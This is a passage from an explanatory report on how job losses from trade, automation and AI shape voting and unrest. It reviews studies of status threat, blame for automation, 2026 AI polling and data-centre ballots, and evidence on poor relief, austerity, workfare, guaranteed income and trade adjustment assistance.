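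Mutz estimates that the candidates' changing positions on trade raised the chance of a Republican vote by almost 5 percentage points, and that their changing positions on China raised it by roughly half as much. A growing preference for hierarchy, the survey's most direct measure of status threat, raised it by only about 1 point. Most of the case that status threat moved votes therefore depends on treating opinions about trade as opinions about status.

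The sociologist Stephen Morgan rejected that step. Morgan (2018), in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, noted that Trump had campaigned on trade as a matter of jobs and wages, and that voters had clearly noticed his position. Morgan re-analysed a second survey that Mutz had used to explain why people without degrees favoured Trump. In Mutz's version, holding economic circumstances constant barely reduced the education gap, from 8.4 points to 7.1, while holding status threat constant reduced it to 0.6. Morgan moved the questions on trade and China from status to material interests. He also added people's views of the national economy, which Mutz had left out of this comparison, to material interests. For white respondents, and without controlling for party loyalty, the results were:

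| What Morgan held constant | Extra support for Trump among white people without a degree (points) |
|---|---|
| Background only | 24.2 |
| Background and material interests | 7.3 |
| Background, material interests, immigration and foreign policy | 1.0 |
| Background and status threat | 0.6 |

Morgan concluded that "the horse race is probably a tie". These figures are correlations, and Morgan did not claim that they reveal causes. A voter who already liked Trump, for example, may have adopted his views on trade. Morgan also argued that the survey that followed the same people over time was consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status. Mutz defended the original analysis in *Response to Morgan* (2018), but the two did not agree on how to classify opinions on trade.

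Mutz's finding about falling incomes is better supported than the claim in her paper's title. The finding about job loss is much less certain, because few people in the survey were looking for work. The published margins of error are consistent with anything from job loss cutting the odds of voting Republican by more than 90 per cent to job loss tripling them.

The survey also began in 2012, after most of the China shock was over. A worker laid off in 2003 and still angry about it would show no change between the two interviews. Autor and colleagues found that nearly all the extra Republican gain in exposed counties between 2000 and 2016 had appeared by 2008. Imports could therefore have shifted presidential votes even if personal finances had no effect on them after 2012.

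Opinions about AI will be just as hard to classify. A solicitor who wants to ban AI from legal work may be protecting their salary, the profession's status, or both.

### What people would lose besides pay

Julian Jacobs, affiliated with the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, studied this question for AI in *What is Work For?* (2026). For the study, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, which sells AI, supported the survey.

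Jacobs starts from a simple model. With everything expressed in money:

**income needed to give up a job willingly = current pay + what work provides besides pay − what would replace it outside work**

Suppose a woman earns £40,000 a year, values the purpose and company her job gives her at another £10,000, and thinks she could find £4,000 worth of that elsewhere. She would need £46,000 a year to leave willingly, so replacing only her salary would leave her £6,000 worse off.

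Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers by what mattered most to them in a job. For a third it was the work itself, for 26 per cent pay and benefits, for 23 per cent the company of others and for 17 per cent status. The proportions were similar for high and low earners and for office and manual workers. The workers were then asked whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps to 120 per cent. Three-quarters would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth refused even 120 per cent. Among those who most valued the work itself, 23 per cent refused, compared with 14 per cent of those who worked mainly for pay.

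India raises the overall figure, because 29 per cent refused there and the online sample was mostly graduates. In the other three countries, 16 to 18 per cent refused. The money was also hypothetical, so it was easy to refuse. Even so, the answers suggest that cash support would leave some displaced workers feeling they had lost something.

People who valued status most were willing to leave their jobs for the smallest payments, which seems to conflict with the idea that they are reluctant to give those jobs up. More than half said they would look for other work or start a business, so they may have expected to gain status elsewhere. They might not be able to do so if the other jobs had also been automated.

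Jacobs also asked whether AI would be good or bad for national politics. People who worked mainly for pay were the most pessimistic to begin with, but their pessimism rose less steeply with expected harm to jobs in their industry. For each standard deviation of expected harm, it rose by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 to 0.54 in the three groups who valued work for other reasons. The difference is real but fairly small, and the pay-motivated reacted strongly too.

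The result also depends on which threat one looks at. People who thought AI would replace their own job were, if anything, less pessimistic about its effect on politics. Many of them expected AI to be good for jobs in their industry, so they may have been enthusiasts who expected AI to do a lot.

Jacobs stresses that all these data are correlational. Gloomy people may expect the worst for both jobs and politics, and satisfying jobs may teach people to value work for its own sake. People who expected more harm to jobs in their industry were no more likely to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party, and those who valued the work itself were less likely to. In Britain, people who worked mainly for pay or for the work itself favoured more redistribution if they expected more harm.

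## Whom people blame: foreigners, governments or AI

When people lose their jobs, which party gains from their anger depends partly on whom they blame. Suppose software takes over an accountant's work. She might blame the company that made it, the employer who bought it, the government that did nothing, or immigrants who had no part in it. If she blames immigrants, radical-right parties already have a programme to offer her. If she blames the AI company, she may want a tax or a ban, which left-wing politicians are more likely to offer. If she blames the government, any credible opposition party could win her vote.

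Workers threatened by earlier machines often seem to have blamed foreigners. Americans are more openly hostile to AI than they were to industrial robots, but few treat it as the country's main problem. The AI industry's worst defeats at the polls so far have been more about electricity, water and land than about jobs.

### Blaming foreigners for automation

In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) write that technology and changes in domestic demand have eliminated far more American manufacturing jobs than imports have. They cite an estimate that Chinese imports caused 10 per cent of the manufacturing job losses of the 2000s, or nearly 20 per cent with indirect effects. Yet 56 per cent of Americans in a 2017 survey blamed trade more than automation, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Midwestern Trade Skepticism Associated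 with Education Level*.

Automation hardly featured in American politics in 2016. In that year's American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. In the same survey, workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after allowing for their education, party and income. The pattern also held among workers such as teachers and restaurant staff, who face almost no competition from imports.

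That last result is the best sign that some of the blame was misplaced. But the risk scores were forecasts of which jobs computers might one day do, and most of these workers had not lost anything to a machine. They may have disliked trade and immigration for other reasons.

Americans have long liked technology, even when they worried about its effect on jobs. *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) argues from a survey experiment that people resolve this conflict by supporting restrictions on outsiders, which they hope will protect wages and jobs at home. *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* (Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc) emphasises that foreign workers visibly benefit when a company moves a factory abroad, while automation benefits no obvious group of outsiders. This fits with *US versus Them* (Mansfield and Mutz, 2013), which found that Americans' opinions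 of offshoring reflect how they feel about other groups.

AI may be easier to blame than robots were, because much of the profit could go to a few well-known companies with famous bosses. A populist party could add these companies and their bosses to its story about a corrupt elite without mentioning foreigners.

Telling people more about automation might not change whom they blame. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three experiments in which Baobao Zhang made people more aware of automation at work. This neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for preparing workers for new technology. People may have kept blaming trade because politicians were offering tariffs and border controls, while hardly anyone was proposing policies to address automation.

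This could also explain why Anelli and co-authors found that Europeans vulnerable to robots leaned towards radical-right parties that rarely discussed robots. Those voters may have blamed immigrants for the effects of automation. They may equally have wanted to punish the established parties or felt that they were losing status. Their votes alone don't show which explanation is right.

### One factory closure with six causes

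Di Tella and Rodrik tested whether the cause of job loss affects what people want the government to do. In the summer of 2018, they showed American volunteers a short invented news article about a garment factory. In six versions, the factory was about to close, eliminating 900 jobs, and an employee described the "devastating consequences". These versions differed only in the cause of the job losses. A seventh version mentioned no job losses.

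Each person then chose whether the government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lost their jobs, or put tariffs on imported clothes. The analysis covers 5,685 people, excluding those who answered too quickly or admitted to not paying attention. The table shows how many chose tariffs, allowing for differences in background and politics.

| Cause given in the article | Chose tariffs |
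|---|---|
| No job losses | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| Automation | 14% |
| Falling demand for the product | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses there | 29% |

Replacing "France" with "Cambodia" raised support for tariffs by six points, although the workers' losses were identical. Automation raised support by about five points, even though a tariff would not remove the machines.

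Among people who read about no job losses, 70 per cent chose financial help, making it by far the most popular choice. Support for it rose by 3 to 7 points when the closure had nothing to do with trade, but only the increase for bad management was clearly more than chance. Support fell when production moved abroad. In the Cambodian version, the share choosing tariffs rose by 20 points and the share choosing to do nothing fell by 13, so the share choosing financial help must have fallen by about 7.

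Di Tella and Rodrik conclude that people care about what caused a loss as well as its size. They suggest that respondents did not want tariffs when bad management caused the loss, because tariffs would also have helped the managers.

The experiment is limited evidence about whom people blame for automation, because tariffs were the only restriction on offer. Respondents who wanted to tax the machines or slow their introduction couldn't choose those policies, and may have picked tariffs as the closest option to saving the factory. The fall in support for financial help doesn't prove that people turned against it, since they couldn't choose both help and tariffs.

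A newer experiment by Anelli and co-authors offered a wider choice of policies and showed workers videos of AI performing the main task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. In both experiments, a threat to jobs did little to increase demand for help with the consequences. If a government in the imagined country offered only money, many voters might still want it to stop the cause of the threat.

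People's reactions to Di Tella and Rodrik's article also depended on their politics. Stories about production moving abroad raised support for tariffs by 33 points among Donald Trump's supporters and by 9 points among Hillary Clinton's. After reading them, Clinton's supporters were as protectionist as Trump supporters who had not read about job losses. The automation story raised support for tariffs by 8 points among Trump's supporters and had no effect on Clinton's.

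The trade stories added about 20 points whether or not people had been to college, but only 8 points among those with postgraduate degrees. Most of the displaced graduates in the imagined country might therefore be as ready as other workers to blame foreigners if a politician gave them a reason. However, the study measured reactions minutes after people had read a single article, and its volunteers were younger and better educated than their country's population.

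### American opinion of AI

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to protect American workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

People worry about AI for reasons other than jobs, so hostility to it is weak evidence that they blame it for unemployment. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. More respondents expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives.

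Voters' dislike of AI has not made it a leading political issue. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, notes that 46 per cent of voters had negative feelings about AI earlier in 2026 and 26 per cent had positive ones, but AI did not appear in Gallup's regular poll on the country's most important problems. McGuire expects that to change before the 2028 presidential election, as AI starts to disrupt more people's lives.

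Neither main party has a clear advantage on AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. Yet Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI.

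Battiston and colleagues studied why AI had not become a bigger issue. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who had not read any political message, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

Other participants first read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. The pessimistic version, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. The optimistic and balanced versions made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Views moved most when the statement contradicted what people already believed, so the messages tended to bring opinions closer together and would be of little use to a party looking for an issue to energise its supporters.

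Participants could also sign a real petition online. About 43 per cent said they would, but only around 3 per cent did. Having to click through to another website may have deterred some people who cared, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat worried survey answers as a sign of coming unrest.

Hall expects a backlash only once unemployment has risen and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. Employers are already supplying part of that story. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that American companies cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of the total. Some companies may be using AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted to make. That may not matter much politically, because workers are still told that AI is the reason.

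### What politicians propose

Parliamentary speeches show what politicians are offering people who worry about AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used word lists in many languages to pick out 19,411 that might be about AI. An AI model that was not told the speaker's party then classed 5,317 of these as dealing with AI and work. The model agreed with the main human coder on relevance in 97.8 per cent of the 538 speeches that both had classified.

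For each speech, the model recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted to do about it.

| Proposed response | Examples | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage adoption | Public investment, help for firms | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict | Limits on surveillance, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Train workers | Retraining, lessons in using AI | 20.6% |
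| Compensate losers | Unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

Chueri and Törnberg think compensation is so rare partly because there is not yet a large, stable group of people who have lost out to AI. If so, the 2.3 per cent reflects how early it is, and politicians may still be willing to compensate people later. But the speeches suggest that few parliaments have been preparing such a policy.

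The radical left was the most hostile to AI. It described AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten of the speeches where it took a clear view, and its main response was regulation or restriction. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but on balance favoured adoption.

Radical-right parties sided with conservatives and liberals on AI. At least four-fifths of their speeches that took a clear view presented it as an opportunity, and about a third mentioned a threat (some did both). This is surprising because automation has tended to push the voters exposed to it towards these parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right politicians apply their usual concern with national strength to AI, and worry more about falling behind other countries than about workers losing jobs.

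An office worker who blamed AI would therefore find more sympathy on the radical left. But a radical-right party could still win her vote by talking about immigration, as such parties apparently did with workers exposed to robots. The party could also change its position on AI. The Republicans nominated John McCain, a committed free trader, for president in 2008, and eight years later nominated Donald Trump, who campaigned against trade deals.

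These speeches were made in parliament before any mass job loss, and politicians may talk differently when campaigning. Even in early 2026, AI and work came up together in only about 0.6 per cent of speeches. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, so some positions may change when the government changes.

### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, have been the clearest political target so far. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, cited by Cameron, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, of which 40 went against development. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* puts the number of measures at 45, so the total depends on what one includes.

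Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Voters in Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Piqua banned all data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had made data centres central to his campaign, won the state's Senate race, though the result alone does not show that the issue won him votes.

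Most of the reported reasons for opposing data centers had little to do with losing work to AI. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, the land the sites take up, and noise from generators and cooling systems. Opponents also wanted local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and were angry about utility costs and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year (PBS News, 2026, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

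Worries about data centres and worries about jobs can conflict, because a new data centre brings some jobs to its town. People can also have one worry without the other. Someone may use AI happily at work but object to a noisy data centre next door, or fear losing a job to AI without caring where the computers are. Cameron describes data centres as a stand-in for broader worries about the cost of living, but adds that fear for jobs partly drives opposition to AI in general. Ballots do not record voters' motives, so nobody can say how many of these votes were about work.

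Some Texans directed their anger at state politicians. Data centres there are exempt from sales tax, an exemption that one research group expects to cost the state close to $3.3 billion. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, had called for an end to the exemption. A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that voters, especially in rural counties, blamed "the same people who are closing our schools". A left-wing or right-wing populist could use that story, because it sets ordinary people against politicians who favour big companies.

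The result of 40 out of 41 overstates how united the country is, because measures usually reach the ballot only where data centres are already controversial. A Bowling Green State University poll better reflects opinion across Ohio, and 71 per cent of its respondents also supported a temporary ban on new construction.

Data centres are also a target that local voters can act against, because a town can refuse to allow one but can't stop a bank in another state from replacing its accountants. In earlier cases, unrest was most likely where people could gain something from it, and the same may be true of peaceful campaigns. But blocking one site would save few office jobs, because companies can run the same software in data centres elsewhere.

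### Attacks on AI companies and their staff

Some hostility has gone beyond voting, as in the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. Nobody has shown a link between such attacks and mass job loss. Cameron reports that in November 2026 economists at Goldman Sachs still said a wave of layoffs caused by AI had yet to arrive. A lone attacker may also be acting on a fear of human extinction, a private grudge or an illness. There have been too few attacks to test for a link with job loss, as researchers were able to do for the Swing riots.

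Claims that office workers are "sabotaging" AI need similar caution. One widely quoted survey came from Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, and it counted refusing to use such tools as sabotage.

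## Income support, spending cuts and unrest

Governments have long tried to prevent unrest by paying people who have lost their income. There is fairly good evidence that deep spending cuts lead to unrest. The evidence that generous support prevents it is weaker, and support seems better at calming people in urgent need than at winning back populist voters.

### Poor relief and food riots

A law of 1601 required every English parish to tax local property and support its own poor. People who could not feed themselves applied to an official called the overseer, and most of those who got help could go on living at home. They had a legal right to relief, and the parish could raise the tax when more people needed it. Elsewhere in Europe, relief depended more on donations and on the discretion of local authorities. In the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per person as France. By the early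 nineteenth century about a tenth of the population received relief, as Clark and Page (2000) note in *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?*

Some supporters of poor relief thought it made new machines easier to accept. Sir Frederick Eden, an early social investigator, argued in 1797 that machines made the country richer even when they put people out of work, and that relief could reduce the harm to those who lost their jobs.

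Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, tested whether poor relief reduced unrest by comparing relief in 39 counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the years after each date. The average county had 0.78 food riots a year. Relief averaged about seven and a half shillings per person per year, and an extra six shillings (one standard deviation) was associated with roughly half as many riots. Parishes tended to spend more when harvests failed and riots were likely, so the true reduction in riots could be larger.

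But the result is fragile. For most of the dates, relief is measured by all the local tax a county raised, only part of which went to the poor. The effect also lost statistical significance when Greif and Iyigun allowed for changes that affected the whole country at once. It reappeared, but more weakly, when they left out the last period, 1816 to 1830, in which counties with more relief had more riots. Greif and Iyigun argue that the authorities had by then stopped using relief to keep order, and that relief was increasing the population and so adding to poverty.

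They also tried two instrumental variables, the amount of usable land in a county and its population loss in the Black Death. Both predict relief only weakly. In other regressions, both still predict riots among counties with equal relief, which suggests that they also affect unrest in some other way.

The failure after 1815 matters most here because threshing machines were then taking labourers' winter work. The Swing rioters had a legal right to relief, and some of them drove out the officials who ran it. Higher relief was also associated with more protests over land and enclosure. Relief may have calmed the hungry but not those who had lost land or work, although food riots are the only kind of unrest that the study links to lower relief.

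### Budget cuts across Europe

Research on cuts covers more places and a more recent period. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They measured unrest by adding up the riots, anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the *New York Times*.

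| Change in government spending | Average incidents per country per year |
|---|---|
| Increase | Just under 1.4 |
| Moderate cut | About the same |
| Cut of more than 3% of GDP | 2.7 |
| Cut of 5% of GDP or more | About 4 |

A recession could cause both the cuts and the unrest. Ponticelli and Voth therefore estimated:

**incidents per 10 million people = β × change in spending as a share of GDP + the effects of growth, population, form of government and last year's unrest**

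They also controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of Europe in the same year. A spending cut of 2.5 points of GDP, one standard deviation, added 0.16 incidents per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.72. For a country whose output was shrinking by 2 per cent, cutting spending by 10 points instead of 1 raised the predicted number from 0.11 to 0.72. (The article's text gives the higher figure as 1, but its table gives 0.72.) With the cut kept at 1 point, a 10 per cent fall in output instead of 2 per cent raised the predicted number only from 0.11 to 0.27. For the years after 1970, they also controlled for unemployment and inflation, and the link between spending cuts and unrest was no weaker.

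Controls can't remove every effect of a bad economy, so Ponticelli and Voth also used an instrumental variable, based on the idea that governments copy their neighbours. For each country, they averaged the previous year's spending changes elsewhere, giving nearby countries more weight. They left out countries that had unrest that year, in case protests had spread across the border. When neighbours cut spending by one point of GDP, a government typically cut about half a point the next year. Using only these copied cuts, they estimated that a 2.5-point cut added 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, ten times the estimate without the instrument.

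Ponticelli and Voth suggest that governments avoid cuts when they fear unrest, which would make the ordinary estimate too small. That could explain part of the tenfold gap, but the gap is large. Neighbouring countries often face the same crisis, and controlling for growth in those countries may not remove all of the crisis's effects.

If the imagined country has 60 million people and responds to lost income tax by cutting spending by 3 per cent of GDP, the ordinary estimate implies about one extra incident that year, and the other about 12. Both figures are rough, because the imagined country's economy is growing and large cuts have usually come in worse times. Spending is also measured as a share of GDP, so a boom can look like a cut even when nobody loses any money. If spending starts at 40 per cent of GDP and stays the same while output grows by 5 per cent, its share falls to 38.1 per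 cent, which would be recorded as a cut of nearly two points.

People often protested before the cuts took effect. In November 1995 the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented an austerity plan to parliament, and most of the protests followed within weeks. Civil servants and utility workers organised many of them. Unlike the people of Marienthal, these workers had jobs, unions and a government that could withdraw the plan.

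The link between cuts and unrest was clear only in full democracies, perhaps because other governments suppressed protests or newspapers didn't report them. It was also stronger in countries with more telephones. Tax rises had no clear effect on unrest, but Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that they raised the Nazi vote. A policy may therefore change how people vote without causing unrest. Cuts may also cause unrest without changing how people vote, since earlier studies that Ponticelli and Voth cite found that governments do not usually lose votes after austerity.

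### British welfare cuts and the Brexit vote

Britain is the best-known exception. A Conservative-led coalition took office in 2010 and cut real spending on welfare and social protection by about 16 per cent per person. Poor places lost most because more of their residents received benefits. By one estimate, the annual loss per working-age adult was £914 in Blackpool and £177 in the City of London.

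Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, links these cuts to support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a populist party whose main aim was to leave the European Union. One part of the study compares how much UKIP's vote rose after the cuts in districts that lost more and in those that lost less. This difference-in-differences design assumes that, without the cuts, UKIP's vote would have changed by the same amount in both.

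The other part follows the same individuals over time in a survey of about 40,000 households. One reform, known as the bedroom tax, cut housing benefit for social housing tenants with a spare bedroom. Support for UKIP rose among affected tenants after the cut. Some fell behind with the rent and others moved to smaller homes. People who lost money from the welfare reforms also became more likely to think that public officials did not care about them.

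Fetzer's summary of *Did austerity cause Brexit?* estimates that austerity raised UKIP's vote share by between 3.5 and 11.9 points, depending on the election. UKIP did well in the same places as Leave, and Fetzer uses this link to calculate that without the cuts, Leave's 52 per cent would have been at least 6 points lower and Remain would have won easily.

That last step is the weakest. It converts votes for a party into votes in a referendum, and its result depends heavily on which elections are used. Fetzer's 2018 draft of *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* used local elections and estimated that austerity raised the Leave vote by up to 9.5 points. McKay and Bailey (2018) point out in *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof* that the 2014 European elections imply only 2 to 5 points. Leave won by 3.8 points, so even 2 points moving from Leave to Remain would have narrowly reversed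 the result.

The effects on individuals also seem too small to explain the larger figures. McKay and Bailey note that the reforms Fetzer studied directly affected about a tenth of the population, and that those people were 7 per cent more likely to favour Brexit. If that means 7 percentage points, the direct effect on the national vote was about 0.7 points. The rest would have to come from other cuts, or from people who saw their neighbours or local services suffer. This is possible, but the survey of affected tenants can't show it.

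McKay and Bailey also think UKIP gained because after 2010 it began to campaign among poorer, less educated voters. Fetzer replies in *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019) that UKIP does not seem to have targeted local elections in hard-hit places in a way that could explain the effect, but accepts that the data are imperfect. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also titled *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), describes the argument as fairly convincing but suggests that the places that lost most may instead have already been moving towards UKIP, or that voters there may have been reacting to the national economy.

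Another objection is that UKIP voters were less opposed to austerity than other voters were, which is true, although about half of them still thought the cuts had gone too far. Older people, whom the government largely spared from cuts, were also more likely to vote Leave. Fetzer answers that many of them had wanted to leave the EU for years, and that working-age people who changed their minds decided the result. He attributes roughly 35 of Leave's 52 percentage points to lifelong opponents of the EU and 6 to 11 to austerity.

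The cuts probably helped UKIP, but it is much less certain that they decided the referendum. Fetzer seems to have become more cautious in his wording. The draft's abstract called the link between the cuts and UKIP support causal, while the published abstract calls it a "significant association". Britain's deficit was about 10 per cent of GDP in 2010, so any government would probably have made some cuts. It is therefore more realistic to compare the actual cuts with smaller or differently distributed ones than with no cuts at all.

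Fetzer also connects the cuts to earlier job losses. In places that faced more Chinese competition, the number of people claiming benefits rose steadily until 2010. The welfare state had been replacing part of the income that less educated people were losing, and then the government cut that support. If this is right, benefits can delay the political effects of displacement for years, and a later government can trigger those effects by cutting benefits.

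### Public works in India and the United States

Governments can also offer work instead of cash. In rural India, poor monsoons lower incomes, which used to increase conflict. In 2006 the government began guaranteeing rural households 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (Fetzer, 2020) compares how violence responded to rainfall before and after the guarantee reached each district. The link between poor rains and conflict disappeared once the scheme was running, according to *Can workfare programmes moderate violence?*, the IGC's summary of an early version of the research.

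The likely mechanism, which Dube and Vargas tested in Colombia, is that armed groups attract more recruits when wages fall. Suppose farm work pays 100 rupees a day in a normal year and 40 in a drought, and an armed group offers the equivalent of 60. Some labourers will join the group in a drought. If the government pays 80 rupees a day for building roads, they can earn more from that than from the armed group.

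A separate study of the same scheme, *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (2014), found a large long-run fall in violence by Maoist rebels. The fall was concentrated in districts where the local government was already capable of running the scheme, which gives people a legal right to work but relies on officials to provide the jobs and pay the wages.

India's results are the best evidence that income support can prevent violence, but most rich countries have no rebel army recruiting poor labourers. An unemployed accountant in the imagined country is also unlikely to see 100 days of roadbuilding at the minimum wage as a substitute for a career.

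America's New Deal is a closer parallel in one respect, because it responded to mass unemployment in an industrial democracy. Caprettini and Voth found that residents of places that received more New Deal money in the 1930s were more patriotic in the Second World War. These residents bought more war bonds, volunteered more often and won more medals for bravery.

That is evidence of loyalty, but not of less unrest. The United States had large strike waves in 1934 and 1937, while relief spending was high. New Deal laws had made it easier to form unions, so workers had a better chance of winning strikes. The extremist vote stayed small. In 1936 the Union Party, which drew on Huey Long's old movement, won less than 2 per cent of the presidential vote, although one national result can't show that relief was the reason.

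Public spending can also build loyalty to an authoritarian government. Fetzer's draft cites research by Nico Voigtländer and Voth suggesting that highly visible motorway construction helped Hitler gain and keep power. Jobs and relief may strengthen whichever government provides them, which protects democracy only if that government supports it.

### Why support may do less for votes

In 2019, the political scientist Jane Gingrich found that compensating people who had lost out from new technology did little to stop them voting for right-wing populist parties. This fits Margalit's doubts about what welfare spending can do.

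Tim Vlandas and Daphne Halikiopoulou analysed seven rounds of the European Social Survey and found that several welfare policies reduced support for the far right among people at high economic risk, including the unemployed, low-paid workers, people on temporary contracts and pensioners.

Both findings can be true because they concern different people. Unemployment benefits, however generous, help people who have lost their jobs, but not the clerks in Kurer's study, who kept their wages but saw their occupation shrink. Surveys like these also can't rule out that countries with generous welfare states differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions or fewer capable populist leaders.

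Cuts may have larger political effects than equally large increases. In Gurr's terms, people who have come to rely on a benefit feel entitled to it, so losing it opens a gap between what they expect and what they get. A benefit that has existed for decades, meanwhile, may earn a government no gratitude. This would explain why the pooled studies of populism found austerity among the most consistent causes, while Gingrich found little effect from compensation. It also fits the raw European figures, in which unrest rose only after large cuts. No study here compares an increase and a cut of the same size, so the idea remains a guess.

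The conclusion that income support reduces unrest more than it changes votes is also tentative. The evidence that it reduces unrest comes mostly from studies of poor labourers facing hunger or a failed harvest, while the studies of voting mostly cover richer countries and less urgent losses. The difference may therefore reflect how poor the recipients were rather than a difference between rioting and voting.

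### Guaranteed income

Some people propose a guaranteed income, a regular payment with no requirement to work, to prevent unrest if AI displaces many workers. Trials so far offer only modest support for this idea. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month and kept paying those who found work. In a survey afterwards, recipients reported more trust in other people and in institutions than unemployed people outside the trial did. But fewer than a third of the recipients answered, and those who did may have been more contented than the rest.

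A larger payment in the United States seems to have changed recipients' politics less. From late 2020, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. David Broockman and co-authors found little effect on the recipients' political attitudes or participation. This is a better test than the Finnish survey because the larger payment was assigned at random and most people stayed in the study.

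Neither trial provides much evidence about unrest after mass job loss. The recipients had not all just lost careers to the same technology, and they knew the payments would end. A national programme would also affect non-recipients, through higher taxes or arguments over who deserved help. Jacobs's 2026 survey suggests that some displaced office workers would feel worse off even if their full salary were replaced.

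The cost depends on who gets the money. Suppose the imagined country has Britain's output, roughly £3 trillion a year. Paying all 1.5 million displaced workers half their old salary of £40,000 would cost £30 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP. England's parishes spent a larger share, about 1.7 per cent, on relief in 1803. Paying £10,000 to each of 50 million adults would cost £500 billion, nearly 17 per cent of GDP. Universal payments would reach people who kept their jobs but felt threatened, but funding them by cutting other services could provoke the kind of unrest that Ponticelli and Voth found.

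## Retraining, trade adjustment and regional aid

Income support doesn't teach people a new trade or bring employers to their town, so governments have also paid for retraining, put money into declining regions and negotiated the closure of dying industries. A policy's effect on workers' jobs and earnings can differ from its effect on their politics. American retraining seems to have raised the earnings of people who received it, but it reached too few workers to matter much in elections. Tariffs on Chinese goods did not detectably increase employment in the areas they protected, yet voters there rewarded the president who imposed them.

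### Who could get Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962. President Kennedy was cutting tariffs and argued that workers harmed by foreign competition should not bear the full burden. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists the program's aims as helping workers move into new jobs, compensating them and reducing political pressure for protectionism.

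Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, describes how people qualified:

1. Three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre sent a petition to the Department of Labor within a year of the layoffs.
2. An investigator decided whether the company had lost sales to imports, had moved production abroad, or was a supplier or customer of a company that had.
3. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that plant within a three-year window qualified, whoever had filed it.

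The programme paid for up to three years of training and extended people's unemployment benefits while they trained. Between 2001 and 2016 the median recipient got about $7,500 a year for courses and $15,000 a year in benefits. Workers aged 50 and over could get wage insurance, which made up part of the difference if their new job paid less than the old one.

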